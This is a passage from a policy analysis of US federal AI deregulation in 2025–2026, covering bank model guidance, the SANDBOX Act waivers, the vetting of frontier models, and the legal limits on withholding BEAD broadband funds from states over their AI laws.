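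The guidance covers ordinary AI models such as that one. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* explains that the guidance explicitly excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and "agentic" AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. This is odd if the aim was to help banks adopt AI. The head of the American Bankers Association welcomed the update partly because the old guidance predated generative AI, even though the new guidance excludes it. A bank that wants a chatbot to draft its reports of suspicious activity no longer has the old guidance, and nothing has replaced it for that use.

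In a passage quoted in FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*, the Federal Reserve attributed the revision to fifteen years of supervisory experience and industry feedback, and to advances in modeling. Neither the Action Plan nor the 2025 request appears in that explanation. The Chamber's complaint may have been part of the feedback, but banks had many other chances to complain in fifteen years. The change gives the Chamber much of what it wanted, but that alone is not evidence that OMB or OSTP passed the request on.

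### The July 2026 regulatory agenda

In July 2026 the administration announced plans for 702 deregulatory actions, with projected savings of $1.5 trillion. The previous year's figure, itself a record, was $211.8 billion, according to *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations* (Revell, 2026).

These totals give very little information about AI. Revell's examples come from environmental protection, agriculture and food assistance. *Trump ramps up war on regulations with 702 cuts in pipeline* (Korte, 2026) describes Treasury plans on college endowment taxes and on deductions for research costs and interest. A repeal of a pollution limit counts toward the 702 whether or not it affects companies that build or use AI.

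The size of the savings is no better as a guide. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the health department expects its whole rule on hospital software to save $1.55 billion. That is only about a thousandth of the agenda's total, although the rule includes the most direct AI repeal of the year. Part of the savings also comes from dropping criteria for outdated technology that have nothing to do with AI. In addition, the agenda lists plans, and agencies may abandon some of them or lose in court.

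To measure progress on the Action Plan's assignment, OMB would have to mark which of the 702 actions remove a barrier to AI and explain how, but the plan did not ask it to do this.

### Waivers under the SANDBOX Act

Some supporters of deregulation would rather suspend rules for particular companies than wait for agencies to repeal them. The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would put OSTP in charge of a program for such suspensions, giving it some of the power it now lacks over other agencies' rules.

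Under the bill, a company developing or using an AI product could ask OSTP for a waiver from a federal regulation. It would have to describe the risks and how it planned to limit them. The agency that enforces the regulation would review the request, but the company could appeal a refusal to OSTP, which could overrule the agency. A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it for a total of up to ten.

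The pipeline company that wants AI to do the first reading of its weld scans now has to persuade the regulator to repeal or amend the rule requiring a technician. Under the bill, it could apply for a waiver and start using the AI while the rule still applied to everyone else. If the AI missed cracked welds, the government could end the experiment without writing a new rule. If the AI did well, the regulator would have the evidence it needs to defend a permanent change in court.

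This is a good argument for waivers in general. A single office required to answer requests might also have spared General Motors its long wait for an exemption it never got.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, opposes the bill. In *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, Nicole Alvarez and Adam Conner argued in September 2026 that it would create "an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation" in the name of innovation. Their concern is reasonable, because so many products now contain AI that a company could probably find an AI-related reason to seek a waiver from almost any rule. A ten-year waiver is also long for an experiment, and it would work much like a repeal for the company that held it, without the notice and comment that a repeal normally requires.

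The power to overrule agencies is the hardest part of the bill to defend. The pipeline regulator employs people who know how welds fail, while OSTP is a small advisory office. If the regulator kept the final decision but had to meet a firm deadline, companies would still get quick answers and the public would still learn from the trials.

### Vetting the most advanced models

While agencies were loosening rules on the use of AI, the White House moved toward more oversight of frontier models, the most capable AI systems. Trump signed executive orders on these models in June and September 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*, the government was negotiating with AI companies by early July over voluntary standards for releasing new models.

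The shift surprised an industry that had expected to be left alone. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that the vetting proposal made some people in the industry long for Biden-style regulation. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) described the result as a "de facto" licensing system. The administration had not published its framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or who was allowed to read it. A framework that companies haven't seen is much harder for them to challenge than a published regulation, which they can contest in comments and in court.

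The vetting policy doesn't seem to have slowed deregulation. The administration announced its 702 deregulatory actions a month after the June order, and ONC dropped the model cards a month after the September order. The two policies also mostly affect different companies. Vetting applies to the few developers that build the most advanced models, whereas the rules on hospital software and bank models matter to thousands of organizations that use much simpler models.

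They could still conflict, because OMB's assignment extends to policy statements and interagency agreements that unnecessarily hinder AI. A vetting system that delays a model's release hinders deployment, so OMB could in principle review it. The administration would presumably answer that the delay is necessary, and the plan leaves that judgment to the administration. The requirement to repeal ten rules for each new one probably doesn't apply to voluntary standards either, because on paper they impose no costs. The White House can therefore add checks on frontier models without amending OMB's assignment, as long as the companies cooperate.

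## Can the government withhold money from states because of their AI laws, and has it?

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The House version would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years, except for laws that make AI easier to use, according to Poynter (2025). In June the Senate's drafters tied the ban to Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD), a $42.45 billion federal grant program for states. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, objected that this held the broadband money "hostage" in the committee's *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old* (2025). The last drafts, which the Senate rejected, would have applied the condition only to states that accepted a share of an extra $500 million.

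The Action Plan, released three weeks later, targeted the same state laws through grants Congress had already authorized. In December 2025, Trump went further with an executive order that singled out BEAD. As of early December 2026, there is no public record of a state losing a grant under either policy. But Louisiana legislators dropped AI bills because they feared losing broadband money, and Missouri legislators had the same worry.

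### The funding test in practice

The Action Plan's test is whether a state's AI rules may hinder the effectiveness of an award, and the answer depends on the project. Suppose a state university applies for a federal grant to try out an AI tutor in public schools. If the state bans chatbots from talking to pupils, the project can't go ahead as planned, and the agency has a good reason to spend the money elsewhere. If the state only requires large AI developers to publish safety plans, the agency would struggle to explain how the requirement affects the tutor.

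OMB could make agencies apply this test by amending the government-wide grant rules it maintains (2 CFR Part 200) so that state AI rules are a factor in choosing whom to fund. It could also send agencies a memorandum, which would be much quicker.

Existing rules require an agency to announce, in its notice of a competitive grant, the criteria it will use to judge applications. An agency that applied the funding test openly would therefore have to include it in a public notice. No such notice has come to light, nor has any OMB memorandum or rule that carries out the assignment. An agency could still privately consider a state's laws when choosing between two good applications, but it would have trouble defending the choice if the reason became public.

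### The December 2025 order

Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on December 11, 2025. It has one clause on BEAD and another on discretionary grants in general, and both differ from the Action Plan's test.

| | Action Plan | Order: BEAD | Order: other grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money at risk | Discretionary grants related to AI | Non-deployment funds, about $21 billion | Any discretionary grant |
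| State laws that count | Rules that may hinder the award's effectiveness | Laws that Commerce lists as "onerous" | Laws that conflict with the order's policy, including those that Commerce lists or the Justice Department challenges |
| Consequence | A smaller award or none | The state is ineligible, as far as federal law allows | Agencies assess whether they may require the state not to pass or enforce such laws |
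| Who acts | OMB and the grant agencies | Commerce | Each agency, consulting the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto |
| Deadline | None | March 11, 2026 | None |

Non-deployment funds are the BEAD money a state has left after covering its network-building grants. States had planned to spend much of it on things like digital literacy classes and devices, until the Commerce Department withdrew its approval for such uses in June 2025.

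The biggest change is in which state laws count. The Action Plan covers rules that would undermine the particular award, whereas the order covers laws the federal government objects to. Under the order, a state could therefore lose money for a road or a clinic because of a law on chatbots. The order says that a patchwork of AI laws undermines broadband, but it makes no such argument for other grants.

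The order gives OMB no new task, and a standard closing clause preserves its director's existing functions. The Special Advisor, who was David Sacks at the time, was assigned to coordinate the agencies. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, a commentary for the legal think tank LawAI, doubted that Sacks, who was already busy, had the staff to review every agency's response. OMB would have been the more natural choice because it already deals with every agency that makes grants. The order doesn't cancel OMB's assignment under the Action Plan, but it gave the administration a second way to pursue the same goal without OMB.

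The order's exception for child safety laws limits only what the White House may propose to Congress, so an agency could in principle still withhold a grant over a state's child safety law.

### The missing list and the delayed guidance

The order gave Commerce 90 days to publish its list of onerous laws and the notice setting the BEAD conditions. Five days before the deadline, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs BEAD, postponed its guidance. NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, said the agency needed more time to review comments, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026).

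There is no sign that Commerce has published its list of state AI laws. AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026* reports that the list was published on March 11 and includes laws from Colorado and California, but this is almost certainly wrong. On April 24, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that agencies had missed the order's deadlines, and Commerce did not answer Axios' questions. The wiki's date is probably the list's due date, given as its publication date by mistake.

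On June 30 Roth told a House subcommittee that guidance on the leftover money would come "this summer". Asked about the AI condition, she said NTIA had made "no final decision", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). Representative Doris Matsui of California replied that Congress had never made broadband money depend on whether a state regulates AI.

NTIA's September 3 notice only opened another round of network building, for homes and businesses the first round had missed. It left other uses to "subsequent guidance" (Roll Call, *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants*, 2026). The next day NTIA said more guidance was not coming right away (Neenan, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026). On September 30 six senators, including two Republicans, were still asking for the guidance (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD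 Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026). NTIA does not appear to have issued it by early December.

The new round could also use $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion of the $21 billion, according to an estimate by a policy institute at New York Law School reported in StateScoop's *NTIA shares long-awaited update on use of leftover BEAD funds*. That would leave roughly $12 billion to $15 billion. The order's bar covers only non-deployment funds, so it presumably doesn't apply to money states spend on building networks.

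The delay has affected every state with leftover money, whatever its AI laws, so it should not be counted as a penalty for regulating AI. New Mexico, for example, is waiting for $293 million, about 43 percent of its BEAD money, according to News From The States' *Regulating AI could threaten federal broadband funding*. But until NTIA decides, a state has little to challenge in court, and its legislators don't know which bills could put its funding at risk.

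A California dispute in November 2026 is easy to confuse with this one, but it did not concern AI regulations. *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reported that advocacy groups urged the state to refuse $1.4 billion in BEAD money because they feared the terms would override state regulations on net neutrality and telephone service, and that NTIA did not give way.

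### Bills that stalled

Louisiana is the best-documented case of lawmakers dropping AI bills because of the threat. They had proposed nearly 20 for the 2026 session. By the end of March, six legislators from both parties had confirmed that they were shelving seven of them, according to the Louisiana Illuminator's *Louisiana scraps some, but not all, AI proposals after Trump threats* (2026). Senator Jay Luneau, a Democrat, gave up a bill on health insurers' use of AI in coverage decisions because it might cost the state federal money. Representative Vincent Cox, a Republican, withdrew one bill to protect musicians from AI imitations and another to make employers disclose their use of AI.

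Cox told reporters that he liked his bills but that rural parishes needed broadband, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding* (2026). Governor Jeff Landry's office had told him that federal officials opposed the bills. Politicians rarely explain so directly why they dropped a bill, but there were other pressures too. The Senate president had heard concerns about unintended effects on health care, and a conservative think tank close to the governor was publicly lobbying against AI regulation.

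The legislature continued to advance some AI bills. Three bills against AI-generated sexual content involving children passed the House or Senate in March. In a policy paper that month, the White House had said states should stay free to protect children. In June Louisiana also enacted a law on AI in political campaigns, as LegiScan's *LA HB459* (2026) records.

Broadband Breakfast (2026) reported that legislators in Missouri warned that a bill on liability for harm caused by AI could cost the state $900 million, more than half of its BEAD allocation. NTIA's chief of staff, Brooke Donilon, had said in March that the agency was looking at only a "handful" of laws that directly affect the development and success of AI. By that description, Luneau's bill on insurers was probably never at risk, though the Missouri bill might have been. Without a list of the laws in question, legislators had to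 guess, and some gave up bills that NTIA might have ignored.

The White House also pressured states without clearly mentioning money. An AI bill in Utah died after the White House sent a memo opposing it mid-session, according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026). In Florida, the House speaker refused to bring up a bill the governor supported, and said he shared the White House's view. Fifty Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump to protest the pressure on Utah and other states. These cases are evidence of the President's influence over his own party, but not of the funding threat's effect.

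Most of the known retreats were in Republican states. Bullock had expected this, citing an argument from the 2025 moratorium debate that small conservative states with large rural populations need BEAD money, while California and New York can do without it. If that is right, the threat works better on the President's allies than on the states whose laws he most dislikes.

Nationally, states kept regulating AI. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, found in June that they were increasingly doing what Trump had warned them against. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) reported that in December CCIA, a technology trade association, described continuing interest from both parties. Colorado repealed the only law that the order criticizes by name, according to *Trump administration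 targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026). But the state's governor had wanted the law gone before the order was issued, so the repeal is weak evidence that the threat worked.

### The limits on grant conditions

A condition must have a basis in the grant's statute and also stay within constitutional limits on what Congress itself may demand of states in return for money. Under *South Dakota v. Dole*, a 1987 Supreme Court case about highway funds and the drinking age, the state must have clear notice of the condition, the condition must relate to the federal interest in the program, and the state must not stand to lose so much money by refusing that it has no real choice. The spending must also serve the general welfare, and the condition must not violate another part of the Constitution, but these two requirements are unlikely to decide a case about AI laws.

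A recent ruling suggests how courts may apply these limits. In 2025 the Department of Transportation required grant recipients to help enforce federal immigration law. That November, a federal court in Rhode Island found the condition unlawful because it exceeded the department's authority, was arbitrary and capricious, and violated the Constitution's spending clause. Bullock considers the ruling the closest precedent for a dispute over AI conditions, though a higher court could still overturn it.

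### Applying the limits to BEAD

BEAD's statute divides the money among states by a formula based on how many locations lack service. NTIA must then approve each state's spending plan. It checks whether the proposed use is in "the public interest", serves the purposes of the act and falls into one of six categories, most of them about building or using broadband. If a state doesn't use its share, NTIA must redistribute the money by the same formula.

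The government's best argument on the merits starts from those approval powers. People pay for fast connections partly to use AI applications. If state laws hinder those applications, demand falls and the new networks are worth less. NTIA could then conclude that giving such a state more money is not in the public interest. The last of the six spending categories also covers any use that NTIA considers necessary for the program's goals, which might suggest that Congress wanted to give the agency wide discretion.

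McGrail (2026) argues in the Lawfare article *The AI Preemption Executive Order's BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles* that this misreads the statute, under which NTIA judges how a state proposes to spend the money, not how it governs in general. If the agency could refuse a state its whole share for an unrelated reason, the formula would mean little. McGrail adds that the government's theory has no limit, because NTIA could also punish a state for its cryptocurrency laws on the ground that blockchain applications use broadband. Bullock can't see how a law that makes AI companies publish information would hinder anyone from building a broadband network.

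McGrail, a former Commerce official, is not neutral because he now works for an AI safety advocacy group, but his reading of the text is convincing. Even if a judge found the BEAD statute ambiguous, the government would face another problem because the statute never mentions AI. The Supreme Court expects clear words from Congress before an agency claims power over a question of great economic and political importance or imposes a condition on states.

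The test of clear notice raises much the same issue, because even if NTIA spells out the condition before a state accepts the money, the condition must also have a basis in the statute. Whether the condition relates to the program's purpose is harder to decide. One expert quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Uncertain Reactions to the Executive Order on AI and BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* thought the order's language on fragmented AI laws was meant to meet this requirement. A judge who accepts that AI drives demand for broadband will probably find the condition related to the program. NTIA will probably have lost already if the judge rejects that theory.

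Coercion is the states' weakest argument. In 2012, the Supreme Court struck down a threat to withhold Medicaid money that made up more than 10 percent of a state's budget. McGrail calculates that West Virginia, one of the most exposed states, would lose about $570 million, or 2.8 percent of its $20.4 billion budget, and only once. Bullock considers a coercion claim at least arguable, but McGrail's figures make it hard to see how a state would win on that ground alone, although the loss is clearly large enough to worry a legislator.

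The states have the better case on the merits, but a court might never rule on it. Congress exempted NTIA's BEAD decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which probably rules out the claim that a decision is arbitrary and capricious. It also sent challenges to a single court in Washington, D.C., and told that court to uphold NTIA unless there was corruption, fraud or similar misconduct. States would answer that a decision outside NTIA's authority is not a decision "under" the BEAD statute, so these limits don't apply. Courts rarely accept that argument, as both McGrail and Bullock acknowledge. Judges are more reluctant to bar constitutional claims, so states would probably lead with the spending clause. The limits on review are the government's main advantage, and a lawsuit could take years even if the states eventually won.

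### Applying the limits to a research grant

The university that wants to test an AI tutor would be in a different position, because a science agency that funds research on merit normally has wide latitude to decide which projects are likely to succeed. According to Bullock, federal agencies give state and local governments about a trillion dollars a year, and more than a quarter of it is discretionary. For some of those discretionary grants, Congress left the agency almost free to choose the recipients.

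If the state bans chatbots from talking to pupils, the agency can turn the university down with little legal risk. Grant reviewers ordinarily consider whether a project can be carried out. That reason relates directly to the program, the agency can announce it in the funding notice, and one research grant is far too small to coerce a state.

Suppose the state's only AI law requires large developers to publish safety plans. The Action Plan's test probably wouldn't justify refusing the grant, because the law doesn't hinder the tutor. Under the December order, the agency could still consider a refusal if the law were on Commerce's list, or it could ask the state to promise not to enforce the law while the grant lasted. The university can't make that promise, because the state's attorney general usually decides whether to enforce the law. The agency would need to find authority for the demand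 in the grant's statute and explain how safety plans relate to tutoring. Unlike NTIA, it would also have to satisfy the Administrative Procedure Act. The Rhode Island ruling would be a more direct precedent here than for BEAD.

The university's main difficulty would be proving that it lost the grant because of its state's AI laws. No applicant is entitled to a competitive grant, and an agency that rejects most proposals can usually point to a stronger one. The university could challenge the criterion itself if the funding notice said that state AI laws would count, but if the agency applied it unannounced, the university might never find out why its proposal was rejected.
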